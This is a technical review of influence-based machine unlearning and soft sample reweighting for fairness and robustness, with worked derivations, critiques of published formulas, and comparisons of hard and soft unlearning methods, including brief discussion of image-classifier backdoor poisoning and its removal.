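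We would expect this curve from the scores. The first deletions remove the few samples with the strongest harmful effect. Later ones remove samples that hardly affect the target metric but may matter just as much for accuracy, because ranking samples by their effect on the metric gives an order almost unrelated to ranking them by their effect on accuracy. In their main tests, Chhabra and colleagues deleted at most 5% of the data, the low end of the range where the gains level off.

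Finding the best cut-off takes time because each trial repeats the unlearning step. For the influence-function method, that step inverts a matrix, and the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Qiao and colleagues therefore suggest 20% as a practical setting, which is enough for the gains to level off on most datasets. But if the gains level off at 5%, this setting deletes four times as much data as necessary, or about 9,400 extra images for a training set the size of CelebA's.

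In their main comparisons, they instead keep deleting the most harmful samples until fairness or robustness stops improving. Neither rule takes accuracy into account, so a developer who cares about accuracy could stop sooner and lose less of it. Continuous weights need no cut-off, because an optimisation sets every sample's weight, with accuracy as a constraint.

### Errors can move to another group

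Making a model forget one group of people can change how it treats others. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They had CLIP choose which of four captions best matched each photograph from CelebA: "a photo of a young woman", or the same for a young man, an old woman or an old man.

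They then made the model forget young women. The simplest method replaces the list of numbers that represents the caption "a photo of a young woman" with zeros, so the model never picks it. In the first of three CLIP versions, accuracy on young women fell from 98.76% to 0%. Accuracy on old women rose by 71.19 points, while accuracy on young and old men changed by less than one point. The other two versions showed the same pattern.

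The model had switched from one female caption to the other. It represents photographs of young women as more similar to those of old women (0.945, where 1 means the same direction) than to those of young men (0.885). So when the caption for young women is gone, the closest remaining caption is usually the one for old women.

The difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy, which Haruna and colleagues call the demographic parity gap, grew from 0.73 to 0.97. But any method that brings one group's accuracy to zero produces a gap as large as the highest accuracy among the others. The new errors fell on young women, while accuracy on old women rose from about 26% to 97%, presumably because the model now classified nearly every woman as old.

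A second method, which adds part of the forgotten caption's representation to the remaining captions, gives clearer evidence of harm to other groups. It also brought accuracy on young women to zero, but accuracy on young men fell by 14.11 points in the same CLIP version and by up to 25.90 points in another. A third method removes from every image the direction that separates young women from everyone else. The gap narrowed to 0.53, but only because the model became worse at recognising most groups. The model still labelled 64.30% of young women correctly, while average accuracy on the other three groups fell from 54.54% to 33.14%.

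These methods change how the model uses its representations to make predictions, without deleting any training data. Haruna and colleagues leave open whether gradient-based unlearning has the same effect. Still, a model that has lost its training samples for one group must also give new members of that group some other answer. Average accuracy can hide such shifts, so a developer who deletes samples to make a model fairer should check accuracy for each group separately.

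### Poison that nobody has found

Deletion can also fail because the forget set is incomplete. In a poisoning attack, someone plants manipulated samples in the training data, and a developer who checks only part of the data will find only some of them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the developer deletes only the samples found.

In one experiment, a small white patch was added to 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and all 500 were labelled as the same class. This creates a backdoor that makes the trained model assign any image with the patch to that class. The model was then retrained without the poisoned images that the developer was assumed to have found. Retraining did not help when the developer had found less than 80% of them. At 80%, 100 poisoned images remain, or 0.2% of the training data, and these were enough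 to keep the backdoor working. When the developer had found every poisoned image, retraining gave the best results of all the methods tested.

Goel and colleagues also swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs. Here, retraining helped steadily more as the developer found more of the false labels. The results probably differ because a model can learn a simple patch from a few examples, whereas confusion between cats and dogs depends on how many labels are wrong.

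The retrained model is the wrong standard for this kind of repair because it relearns the attack from the remaining samples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point. Faster unlearning methods that imitate retraining have the same weakness.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the backdoor when the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images. It shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. A few parameters connect the patch with the false label, and shrinking them disables the backdoor for every image, including the poisoned ones that nobody found. But accuracy on ordinary images fell by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on CIFAR-100. The method did not repair the confusion caused by the swapped labels, because no small group of parameters was responsible for it.

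Full deletion is too weak here. Suppose a developer finds 50 of the 500 poisoned images and they are typical of the rest. Deleting them reduces their weight to 0, but the other 450 keep their full weight of 1. To cancel the effect of those 450 as well, the developer would have to give each of the 50 a weight of −9, a change of −10. Training could not use such a weight directly, because the total loss could then fall without limit as the model got worse on those 50 images.

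*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the model's parameters. The method requires only a small set of samples with the same kind of corruption, not the original training data. It briefly trains the model on these samples to make the fault worse, measures how the parameters change, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original model. The multiple is adjustable, so the correction can go beyond the samples at hand.

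Influence scores offer another way to deal with an incomplete list of poisoned samples. To defend models against attacks on fairness, Chhabra and colleagues deleted whichever samples widened the gap between groups, whether or not an attacker had planted them. This approach needs a validation set on which the damage is visible. An attack on fairness widens the measured gap, but a backdoor has no effect on ordinary images. Influence scores therefore can't trace a backdoor's damage unless the developer knows what the patch looks like and adds it to some validation images.

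## How are continuous weights computed?

Researchers weighted training samples to make models fairer before they used unlearning for that purpose. An early method gives one weight to each group of people. Later methods use influence functions to choose a weight for every sample, and Qiao and colleagues apply such weights to an already trained model.

### One weight for each group

In *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification Without Discrimination* (2012), Kamiran and Calders proposed a method called reweighing. It sorts the training samples into cells by group and label, such as women with approved loans, and gives every sample in a cell the same weight. The documentation of a fairness software library from Holistic AI gives the formula:

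weight = expected share of the cell / observed share of the cell

A cell's expected share is the share it would have if group and label were unrelated. In an invented set of 100 loan applications, 50 are from women and 40 are approved. If approval were unrelated to gender, 20 of the women's applications would be approved. Only 10 are, so each of those 10 samples gets a weight of 2.

| Cell | Samples | Expected number | Weight |
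|---|---|---|---|
| Men, approved | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Men, refused | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| Women, approved | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Women, refused | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

After weighting, both groups have an approval rate of 40%. According to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey by Caton and Haas, reweighing can preserve accuracy better than changing labels or leaving out the sensitive attribute. Caton and Haas also warn that the resulting classifiers can be unstable, and that the process is less transparent because the weights subtly change the data's make-up.

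All ten approved women get the same weight here, even if one of them has a false label. In *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, Li and Liu (2022) found that reweighing and two related methods from Kamiran and Calders did not reliably make models fairer and sometimes made equal opportunity worse.

### Choosing weights with a linear programme

Li and Liu suspect that much of the bias in a dataset comes from wrong labels, such as favourable labels for unqualified people in the privileged group and unfavourable labels for qualified people in the other group. Giving each sample its own weight could reduce the influence of these mislabelled samples without changing that of the rest.

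The method starts from two influence scores per training sample, both measured on validation data. The score mⱼ is the predicted change in the target metric from deleting sample j, and uⱼ is the predicted change in the validation loss, which represents utility. Once the Hessian is available, these scores take little compute because the product H⁻¹∇f is the same for every sample. A program can compute it once and then multiply it by each sample's gradient.

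Let wⱼ be the share of sample j to remove, so that wⱼ = −εⱼ, and let Δ be the current fairness gap. (In the derivation of the influence function, Δ stood for a step in the parameters. From here on it is the gap, as in the papers on weighting.) Li and Liu choose the shares by solving:

minimise w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
subject to
w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ = −Δ
w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ ≤ 0
0 ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 for every sample

The goal is to remove as little weight as possible while completely closing the predicted gap and not raising the predicted loss. The problem is a linear programme because the objective and all the constraints are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers.

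The programme can only weaken samples, but weakening all the others has the same effect as strengthening some, because multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change the best θ (if training uses no regularisation). Li and Liu use this to prove that, under mild conditions, weakening alone can always improve predicted fairness without raising the predicted loss. But their proof shrinks the weights until they fit between 0 and 1, so the improvement may be too small to close the fairness gap. When no choice of weights closes it, they instead minimise the predicted gap, with a limit on the total weight removed.

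The method then retrains the model from scratch with the new weights, so it is not unlearning. On four tabular datasets, it usually made models fairer with about the same accuracy.

The linear programme in Li and Liu's "soft downweighting" method gives nearly binary weights. If it has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region that the constraints allow, where at least n constraints hold exactly (n is the number of training samples). The fairness and utility constraints account for at most two of these, so at least n − 2 weights must be exactly 0 or 1. Li and Liu use 22,622 training samples from Adult, so at least 22,620 are either deleted in full or left as they are. The method is therefore close to binary removal with a better choice of forget set, one that takes accuracy into account.

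The two versions of *IFFair* illustrate this. The "uniform" version gives the same weight, between 0 and 1, to every sample whose deletion should lower the loss on the unprivileged group and raise it on the privileged group. The "diverse" version solves a linear programme much like Li and Liu's, with a separate weight for each sample. By the corner argument, it also leaves at most two samples with a partial weight, whereas the uniform version can leave thousands.

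The experiments covered 28 combinations of seven datasets and four fairness metrics. With logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the uniform version improved fairness by more than half in 17 combinations and the diverse version in 19. The diverse version lowered accuracy on two datasets, by about one percentage point at most. One shared weight improved fairness by this much nearly as often as thousands of separate weights. However, the two versions also select different samples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

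*FairWASP* (2023) criticises earlier weighting methods, including Li and Liu's, for offering no guarantee about how much they alter the distribution of the data. It instead chooses weights that minimise the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points must move to turn one dataset into another.

### The quadratic programme

Qiao and colleagues use the same two scores but allow samples to gain weight as well as lose it. Since a weight change εⱼ has a predicted effect of −εⱼmⱼ on the target metric, their problem is:

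minimise −(ε₁m₁ + … + εₙmₙ) + λ(ε₁² + … + εₙ²)
subject to
ε₁m₁ + … + εₙmₙ ≤ Δ
ε₁u₁ + … + εₙuₙ ≥ 0

The objective adds the predicted change in the metric to a penalty on the squared weight changes. A larger λ penalizes every change more heavily. The constraint with Δ allows the predicted correction to close the gap but not reverse it. The utility constraint keeps the predicted loss from rising.

The squared penalty makes the weights soft. A linear penalty is 1 for either deleting one sample or halving the weights of two. A squared penalty is still 1 for deleting one sample, but only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for halving the weights of two. Many small changes therefore incur a smaller penalty than a few large ones, so almost every sample's weight changes somewhat.

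For robustness, Δ is the current loss under attack, although the papers print a gradient in its place, presumably by mistake. The cap is less useful here than for fairness, where it prevents corrections that would push the gap past zero. A loss cannot fall below zero, so a cap at the whole current loss rules out only impossible corrections. With a small λ, the programme would reduce the predicted loss under attack to zero, which is far too large a change for a local estimate.

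### Four closed-form solutions

The programme has an exact solution that requires no iterative solver. Write m, u and ε for the lists of scores and weight changes, m·u for the sum of the products m₁u₁ + … + mₙuₙ, and |m|² for m·m. The optimality conditions introduce a multiplier for each constraint, β₁ for utility and β₂ for the cap. Neither multiplier can be negative, and each is zero unless its constraint holds with equality. At the solution, the slope must be zero:

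−m + 2λε − β₁u + β₂m = 0, and so ε = [(1 − β₂)m + β₁u] / (2λ)

The best weight changes are therefore always a mixture of the two lists of scores. Which mixture depends on the constraints that bind.

Suppose first that neither constraint binds. Then both multipliers are zero and ε = m/(2λ), so each sample's weight changes in proportion to its effect on the metric. A sample ten times as harmful loses ten times as much weight. The predicted change in loss is −m·u/(2λ), which satisfies the utility constraint when m·u ≥ 0. The predicted correction is |m|²/(2λ), which stays within the cap Δ when |m|² ≤ 2λΔ. If the correction would exceed the cap, ε keeps its direction but shrinks until the correction equals Δ.

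If m·u is negative, following m alone would raise the predicted loss. The solution is to subtract the part of m that lies along u:

r = m − (m·u / |u|²) u

The remainder r satisfies r·u = 0, so weight changes in proportion to r have no predicted effect on the loss. The same reasoning about the cap then applies, with r in place of m. This gives all four cases:

| Case | Conditions | Solution |
|---|---|---|
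| 1 | m·u ≥ 0 and \|m\|² ≤ 2λΔ | ε = m / (2λ) |
| 2 | m·u ≥ 0 and \|m\|² ≥ 2λΔ | ε = Δ m / \|m\|² |
| 3 | m·u ≤ 0 and \|r\|² ≤ 2λΔ | ε = r / (2λ) |
| 4 | m·u ≤ 0 and \|r\|² ≥ 2λΔ | ε = Δ r / \|r\|² |

The sign of m·u determines the direction of the weight changes, and the cap determines their size. Once the cap binds, lowering λ further has no effect on the solution.

The solutions agree with those of Qiao and colleagues, but two of the conditions in their appendix contain errors. Their condition for case 1 is 0 ≤ m·u ≤ 2λΔ, but the upper limit should apply to |m|², because the cap restricts the predicted correction, |m|²/(2λ). Their condition for case 2 is missing a minus sign between |m|² and 2λΔ.

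Qiao and colleagues omit the factor 1/n from the influence scores, which makes the scores n times too large. In cases 2 and 4, the formula then gives weight changes that are n times too small. With 1,000 training samples, combining the printed scores, weights and model update would close only a thousandth of the gap. Their code presumably uses a different scale, since they report large improvements. Li and Liu do not have this problem because they define the Hessian as a sum over the samples instead of an average.

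### A worked example

The next table gives invented scores for four samples. The current gap is 2, and λ is 1. (Over a whole training set the scores would add up to about zero, but they need not for four samples.)

| Sample | Effect of deletion on the gap (m) | Effect of deletion on the loss (u) | Weight change (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +2 | −30/89 ≈ −0.34 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −20/89 ≈ −0.22 |
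| 3 | 0 | −1 | −6/89 ≈ −0.07 |
| 4 | +2 | +1 | +34/89 ≈ +0.38 |

To find the weights, start with m·u = −6 + 1 + 0 + 2 = −3. It is negative, mainly because deleting sample 1 does the most for fairness and the most damage to accuracy. With |u|² = 7, the remainder is

r = m + (3/7)u = (−15, −10, −3, 17) / 7

and |r|² = 89/7, or about 12.7. This is more than 2λΔ = 4, so case 4 applies, and ε = 2r/|r|² gives the last column.

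The predicted change in the gap is −(90 + 20 + 0 + 68)/89 = −2, which closes the gap exactly. The predicted change in the loss is −(−60 + 20 + 6 + 34)/89 = 0. Sample 3 has no effect on the gap, but weakening it slightly offsets part of the increase in loss from weakening sample 1.

Binary removal cannot match this. The table compares the weights with some of the 16 possible subsets of samples to delete.

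| Change | Predicted gap afterwards | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sample 1, the worst for fairness | −1 | +2 |
| Delete sample 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Delete samples 2 and 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Delete samples 1, 2 and 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Delete samples 1, 2 and 4 | 0 | +2 |
| Linear programme: remove 40% of sample 1 and 80% of sample 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic programme | 0 | 0 |

Deleting only the most harmful sample reverses the gap and raises the loss. The gap closes only if all four samples or samples 1, 2 and 4 are deleted, and both options raise the loss. The smallest gap that deletion can leave without raising the loss is 1.

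Li and Liu's linear programme also closes the gap with no predicted drop in performance. It changes the weights of two samples and leaves the other two unchanged, as expected from the corner argument. Because there are only four samples, the two with partial weights make up half of the data, a larger share than they would in a real dataset.

Some of the advantage over deletion comes from being able to increase a sample's weight, rather than from partial weights. Doubling the weight of sample 4 alone would close the gap and lower the loss by 1. This is not the quadratic programme's solution because its squared penalty is 1, compared with 0.31 for the weights in the table.

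A larger λ weakens the correction. At λ = 10, |r|² is below 2λΔ = 40, so case 3 applies. The weight changes shrink to less than a third of those in the table, and the gap falls only from 2 to about 1.36.

### Samples pushed past deletion

The quadratic programme does not prevent ε from falling below −1. If the gap in the example were 6 instead of 2, every weight change would triple, and sample 1 would get ε = −90/89. Its total weight would be slightly below zero, so the correction would go further than deleting it.

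A negative weight works in the one-step update, which only adds up gradients, but it would be a problem for a developer who wanted to check the result by retraining, as it was for the poisoned images. Adding the constraint ε ≥ −1 to the programme would prevent negative weights, but the closed-form solution would no longer apply and the developer would need a numerical solver.

In a large dataset, few samples should reach this point. Suppose the influences of Adult's 30,162 training samples on a gap of 0.15 have a root mean square of 0.0002. In case 2, a sample with an influence of −0.0002 would lose only about 2.5% of its weight. A sample would have to be 40 times as harmful to lose all of it.

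### A correction that need not forget

With changes this small, the method may not unlearn anything, because the samples it weakens keep most of their influence. The equations for case 1 also suggest a different description of the effect on the model.

Stack the gradients of all the training samples into a table G with one row per sample. The scores are then m = (1/n) G H⁻¹∇f, and the model update is

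change in θ = −(1/n) H⁻¹Gᵀε

Putting in ε = m/(2λ) gives

change in θ = −(1/(2λn)) H⁻¹ F H⁻¹ ∇f, where F = GᵀG/n

F is the average product of the sample gradients with themselves, known as the empirical Fisher matrix. For classifiers with the standard log loss, F is close to H when the model fits the data well. One of the inverse Hessians then cancels out:

change in θ ≈ −(1/(2λn)) H⁻¹ ∇f

This is a gradient descent step on the validation metric, preconditioned by H⁻¹, which adjusts the step for curvature as before. The formula no longer contains the individual training samples, so a developer could take nearly the same step directly from the validation data, without computing any weights. The other cases have the same form, but the step has a different length, or a mixture of the metric's gradient and the utility gradient replaces ∇f.

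This means that a fairer model is not evidence of forgetting, but it does not make the correction a worse repair. Chen and colleagues also got good results from a small outside set of counterfactual pairs, without deleting any training samples. A developer can still use the weights to see which samples cause the fault, to retrain, or to apply a different unlearning method.

### When both metrics can improve

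A change that improves one metric without making another worse is called a Pareto improvement. Qiao and colleagues prove that some choice of weights lowers both the predicted fairness gap and the predicted validation loss, provided that three conditions hold:

1. The gradient of the fairness metric and the gradient of the validation loss are linearly independent, so they do not lie along the same line.
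2. The loss is smooth and strictly convex, as the influence function requires.
3. The table G of training gradients has full column rank, which means that the gradients together span every direction in which the parameters can move.

The same result holds for robustness, with the gradient of the loss under attack in place of the fairness gradient.

The proof starts from the fact that the training gradients span every direction, so some set of weights can move the parameters in any direction, at least to first order. The two metrics' gradients do not lie along one line, so at least one direction lowers both metrics. In terms of the four cases, these conditions guarantee that r is not zero. If m were opposite to u, r would be zero, every gain in fairness would reduce accuracy, and it would be best to leave the weights unchanged.

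These conditions are easy to meet for a simple model with many varied samples. They fail for a network with more parameters than training samples, because it has no unique minimum and too few gradients to span every direction. Qiao and colleagues therefore apply the theorem only to the last layer. Sample weights can also lose their effect in such networks for other reasons.

The theorem is weak, however, because it would hold for almost any two metrics and sets no minimum size for the improvement. The improvement is also measured on the validation set. The validation loss still has a slope at θ̂ because training minimised the loss on different data, so some of the predicted gain in utility must come from fitting the validation set and may not carry over to new data.

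Demographic parity also cannot be fully achieved on Adult without losing some accuracy. In Li and Liu's version of the dataset, 31.2% of the men and 11.3% of the women have a high income, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 0.20. Li and Liu point out that their very similar theorem does not contradict this, because it only shows that a model can improve if it is not yet at a local optimum.

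### Using the weights in other unlearning methods

Given the weights, the influence-function method corrects the model in one step by summing −(1/n) εⱼ H⁻¹gⱼ over all samples. Computing the weights takes about 0.03% of the total running time. Qiao and colleagues also used the weights in eight other methods, changing only the last layer in each.

Fisher forgetting and NTK forgetting use the same one-step formula with an approximate Hessian. Fisher forgetting replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives. NTK forgetting uses the neural tangent kernel, which approximates training by treating the network as linear in its parameters. In both methods, the weight multiplies each sample's contribution.

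The usual combination of gradient ascent and fine-tuning raises the loss on the forget set for half of the training time and lowers it on the retain set for the other half. The weighted version merges the two into the stepwise rule described earlier, in which −ε scales each sample's step. The main text of *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* gives this rule with the correct sign, but the appendix has a plus sign in front of ε, which would train the model harder on the most harmful samples.

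SCRUB is a teacher-student method. The original model serves as a fixed teacher, and a copy of it, the student, learns to disagree with the teacher on the forget set while agreeing with it on the retain set. If d is the distance between their predictions on a sample, ordinary SCRUB minimises

average of d over the retain set + average loss on the retain set − average of d over the forget set

with adjustable factors on the first two terms. The weighted version multiplies each sample's terms by its ε and replaces the minus sign with a plus. A forget sample with ε = −1 then acts as before, and one with ε = −0.3 pushes the student away from the teacher about a third as hard.

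The retained samples fit this scheme less well. In ordinary SCRUB, each has a factor of 1, but the quadratic programme assigns a weight change of 0 to a sample that should stay as it is. If that 0 is used as the factor, the sample no longer keeps the student close to the teacher, so the weights don't have the effect the programme calculated.

Another teacher-student method, Bad-T, trains the student to imitate two teachers: the original model on the retain set and a model with random parameters on the forget set. Qiao and colleagues omit the weighted formula because it is similar to SCRUB's. But a negative weight on the forget set would push Bad-T's student away from the random model it is meant to imitate, so the formula would have to use the absolute value of ε.

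The remaining two methods work on the last layer of a network. CF-k continues training it on the retain set, and EU-k resets and retrains it. Qiao and colleagues apply the weighted gradient rule to both. For EU-k, a total weight of 1 + ε would fit the theory better, because a reset layer has to learn from all the data again, not just from the changes.

### Where the influence estimates fail

These weights all depend on the influence scores, which are least certain when many samples change at once. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared the predicted and actual effects of removing large groups of training samples. The predicted and actual effects correlated well even when the prediction errors were large. They also showed mathematically that this correlation arises only under certain conditions and need not hold for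 every dataset.

A high correlation is enough for binary removal, which only requires ranking the samples. Computing continuous weights also requires accurate estimates of the size of each effect. If every actual effect were 1.5 times the estimate, the weights in the worked example would turn a gap of 2 into a gap of −1. If every actual effect were half the estimate, a gap of 1 would remain.

Li and Liu found that the errors grew when they removed groups of 250 samples from Adult instead of single ones. To compensate, they added two settings to their programme and tuned them on validation data. For equal opportunity on Adult with logistic regression, the best settings required the programme to close only half of the predicted gap and to reduce the predicted loss by at least 20% of the largest possible reduction. In effect, the method needed a safety margin to maintain accuracy. Qiao and colleagues'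 method has no such settings, and they suggest that accumulated estimation errors explain its slight losses of accuracy on their larger datasets.

There is a reason to expect smaller errors from soft weights than from deletion. Take the earlier toy example, in which the best θ is the mean of 2, 4 and 12. The influence function predicts that deleting 12 will lower θ from 6 to 4, but the true result is 3. The quadratic programme can aim for the same predicted drop of 2 by spreading the change over all three samples:

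| Sample | Weight change ε | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3/7 | 1.43 |
| 4 | +3/14 | 1.21 |
| 12 | −9/14 | 0.36 |

The weighted mean is exactly 4, as predicted. Deletion cuts the total weight from 3 to 2, which reduces the loss's curvature and lets θ move further than predicted. The soft weight changes add up to zero, so the curvature stays the same. They would add up to about zero in any model trained without regularisation, because the influence scores do. But in most models, samples contribute different amounts to the curvature, so it would still change somewhat and the estimate would no longer be exact.

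The utility constraint relies on the influence function, which measures the slope of the loss but ignores its curvature. A large change in the parameters can therefore raise the actual loss even when the predicted change in loss is zero. The closer a model is to the minimum of its validation loss, the more of the actual increase comes from curvature.

The estimates are even less reliable for deep networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), by Basu, Pope and Feizi, tested them on networks ranging from one small enough to compute the exact Hessian to large image classifiers. The paper attributes some of the variation in the estimates to differences between networks in the shape of the loss around the final parameters. Computing the scores for the last layer alone avoids much of this problem, but the scores then predict the effect of reweighting a sample with the earlier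 layers held fixed, even though that sample also helped to shape those layers.

Someone who trains the model can also manipulate the scores. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, attacked Li and Liu's method by multiplying all the parameters of a logistic regression model by a constant. The scaling leaves every yes-or-no prediction, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it changes the model's confidence, which the gradients and the Hessian depend on. The linear programme then chose different weights, and the models trained with them were considerably less fair. The demographic parity gap differed by up to 16%, while accuracy stayed similar.

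They also tried to make particular images look influential. In each of three image datasets, they picked 50 training images at random and, for each image, looked for a slightly altered model that ranked it first. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images while keeping test accuracy within 3 percentage points of the original. Yadav and colleagues prove that in some datasets no logistic regression model gives a certain sample a high rank, so this manipulation cannot work for every sample.

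Their results should concern honest developers too, because the same samples can have different influence scores in two models that make the same predictions. A weight therefore describes a sample's role in one trained model and is not a fixed property of the data. The influence function also requires the model to be at a minimum of the training loss, and a model with rescaled parameters generally isn't. Yadav and colleagues therefore suggest checking for a minimum before trusting the scores, which would also reveal a model whose training stopped too early.

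## What do direct comparisons show about the target metric and accuracy?

Qiao and colleagues compared hard and soft versions of the same unlearning methods. The soft versions were more accurate in every test and usually fairer or more robust. But they also differed from the hard versions in ways unrelated to partial weights, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the partial weights.

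### How the comparison worked

The main tests used the four datasets from Chhabra and colleagues' work on deletion. The training sets ranged from 18,000 social media comments in Jigsaw to 62,497 photographs in CelebA. Qiao and colleagues measured fairness between men and women on Adult, Bank and CelebA, and between Black people and others on Jigsaw.

The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, with two non-linear layers followed by a linear one, on each dataset. They tested five unlearning methods on the logistic regression, and the same five plus NTK forgetting, CF-k and EU-k on the network. They computed influence scores on a validation set and final results on a separate test set, averaging the results over five random seeds. Every method ran for at most 30 epochs, or passes through the data. The hard versions deleted samples until the target metric stopped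 improving.

Each result is the percentage improvement of the soft version over the hard one. For example, if deletion leaves a demographic parity gap of 0.10 and an accuracy of 80%, improvements of 28.6% in fairness and 5.6% in accuracy would give the soft version a gap of about 0.071 and an accuracy of about 84.5%.

The table gives some of the strongest and weakest results.

| Method | Dataset and model | Target metric | Improvement in target metric | Improvement in accuracy |
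|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with fine-tuning | Bank, logistic regression | Fairness | 98.9% | 2.3% |
| EU-k | CelebA, network | Fairness | 90.0% | 8.4% |
| Influence function | Adult, logistic regression | Fairness | 28.6% | 5.6% |
| CF-k | Bank, network | Fairness | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Bad-T | Jigsaw, logistic regression | Fairness | −0.7% | 7.2% |
| Fisher forgetting | Adult, network | Fairness | −3.4% | 8.5% |
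| Gradient ascent with fine-tuning | Bank, logistic regression | Robustness | 15.9% | 9.5% |
| Influence function | Jigsaw, logistic regression | Robustness | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The soft version was fairer in 46 of the 52 fairness comparisons, equally fair in four and less fair in two. It was more robust in all 52 robustness comparisons, and more accurate in all 104 comparisons. The next table shows the median improvement for each dataset, across both models and all methods.

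| Dataset | Fairness | Accuracy in the fairness tests | Robustness | Accuracy in the robustness tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 14.8% | 4.7% | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Bank | 83.3% | 2.5% | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| CelebA | 40.2% | 6.4% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Jigsaw | 23.5% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 7.4% |

Fairness gains vary widely even within a dataset. On Adult, they range from −3.4% to 84.4%, depending on the model and method. Robustness gains are smaller and more consistent, and none exceeds 16%.

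Qiao and colleagues attribute the two losses of fairness to the limit on computation. This could be true for Bad-T, which trains a student model in many small steps and may have needed more of them. But Fisher forgetting changes the model in a single step and never reaches the limit, so the limit cannot explain its loss of fairness.

The appendix of the paper's earlier version adds tests with equal opportunity as the fairness metric, in which the hard versions always deleted 20% of the training data. The soft versions did better in these tests too. The appendix also covers two much larger image classifiers, ResNet-18 on CelebA for fairness and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for robustness. Qiao and colleagues describe the soft versions as "competitive or superior" on these classifiers, a weaker claim than they make for the small models.

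### Better than the original model

A soft version can outperform the hard one and still be less accurate than the original model. If the original accuracy is 85% and deletion lowers it to 80%, a relative improvement of 3.5% over deletion raises it only to 82.8%. Qiao and colleagues therefore also looked for "free lunch" cases, where a soft version improved both the target metric and accuracy compared with the original model.

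At least one soft method achieved a joint improvement in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset, model and target metric. The exceptions were the fairness tests with logistic regression on CelebA and Jigsaw. Because only one method had to succeed for a combination to count, a developer who picks a method in advance should expect a joint improvement less often than this.

Joint improvements in the target metric and accuracy were largest for logistic regression on Adult and Bank, where Qiao and colleagues trained the model on only 1,000 samples. They attributed this to a smaller accumulated error in the influence estimates.

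The validation data could also explain the gain in accuracy. Adult has 7,530 validation samples and Bank has 6,098, so the soft weights drew on at least six times as many labelled samples as the original model was trained on. The derivation of the weights showed that the soft correction is close to a gradient step on the validation metrics, which can improve accuracy simply by bringing in new data. The hard version used the same validation samples to rank the training data by fairness or robustness, but not to protect accuracy. Training a new model on both the training and validation samples would show how much of the gain the extra data can explain.

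### The cost in time

In influence-function unlearning, the soft weights take 0.03% of the running time, which is a few seconds at most. Both versions spend nearly all their time estimating influence and updating the model. The soft version also needs a second set of influence scores, for accuracy, but these add little time.

The soft version can also save time because it doesn't require trying different deletion rates. It saves less if a developer who deletes samples computes the inverse Hessian once and reuses it for every trial.

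Qiao and colleagues describe their method as free of tuning, which is largely true for fairness when the cap limits the correction. For robustness, the cap is too loose to have an effect in practice, so the user has to choose the penalty λ. Methods that take many small steps also need a learning rate, which sets the size of each step.

### What the percentages hide

The largest percentage gains in fairness are on Bank, which had very little unfairness to begin with. In the logistic regression plots, the fairness axis ends at about 0.03 for Bank, compared with 0.20 for Adult and CelebA and 0.30 for Jigsaw. For the network on Bank, it ends at about 0.01. Cutting a gap of 0.03 by 98.9% removes about 0.03, the same amount as cutting a gap of 0.20 by 15%.

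Gaps this small are also hard to measure. Suppose Bank's 6,098 test customers form two equal groups and the model's predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 across customers. The gap then has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/3,049), or about 0.005. A gap of 0.01 is two standard errors from zero, so a reduction of 90% or more may partly reflect which customers were in the test set. Averaging over five seeds reduces this error only if each seed also draws a new test set.

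Such a gap can mean little. *IFFair* groups customers in the Bank dataset by age, and its neural network had a gap of 0.0066 before any correction. Reweighting changed the gap to −0.0062, which is almost as large but favours the other group.

The most striking figures come from the Bank dataset, but the overall pattern holds without it. The median improvement in fairness is 31% across all 52 comparisons and 29% without Bank.

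Small accuracy gains are similarly uncertain. With about 6,000 test samples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about half a percentage point. The smallest gain, 0.6% for Bad-T on Jigsaw, is about that size. However, chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 104 comparisons, even though many share the same test data.

### An attack that always succeeds

The robustness results depend on how Qiao and colleagues define the attack. A linear model gives each input a score s, and the sign of the score determines its answer. Moving the input by γ times its distance from the boundary changes the score to:

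s − γs = (1 − γ)s

Since γ is greater than 1, the score's sign always flips. If γ = 1.2, for example, a score of 3 becomes −0.6. An attacker who knows the parameters can therefore reverse every answer of any linear model, however the developer weighted its training data. A model with 85% accuracy on ordinary inputs has 15% accuracy under attack, because only the answers it originally got wrong are now right.

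The loss under attack can still fall, but mainly because the model becomes less confident. With the standard log loss, the attacked input in this example has a loss of ln(1 + e^0.6), or about 1.04. Halving all the model's parameters changes the original score to 1.5 and the attacked score to −0.3. The model's answers all stay the same, but the loss falls by 18% to about 0.85, which is a larger improvement than any robustness gain in the comparison.

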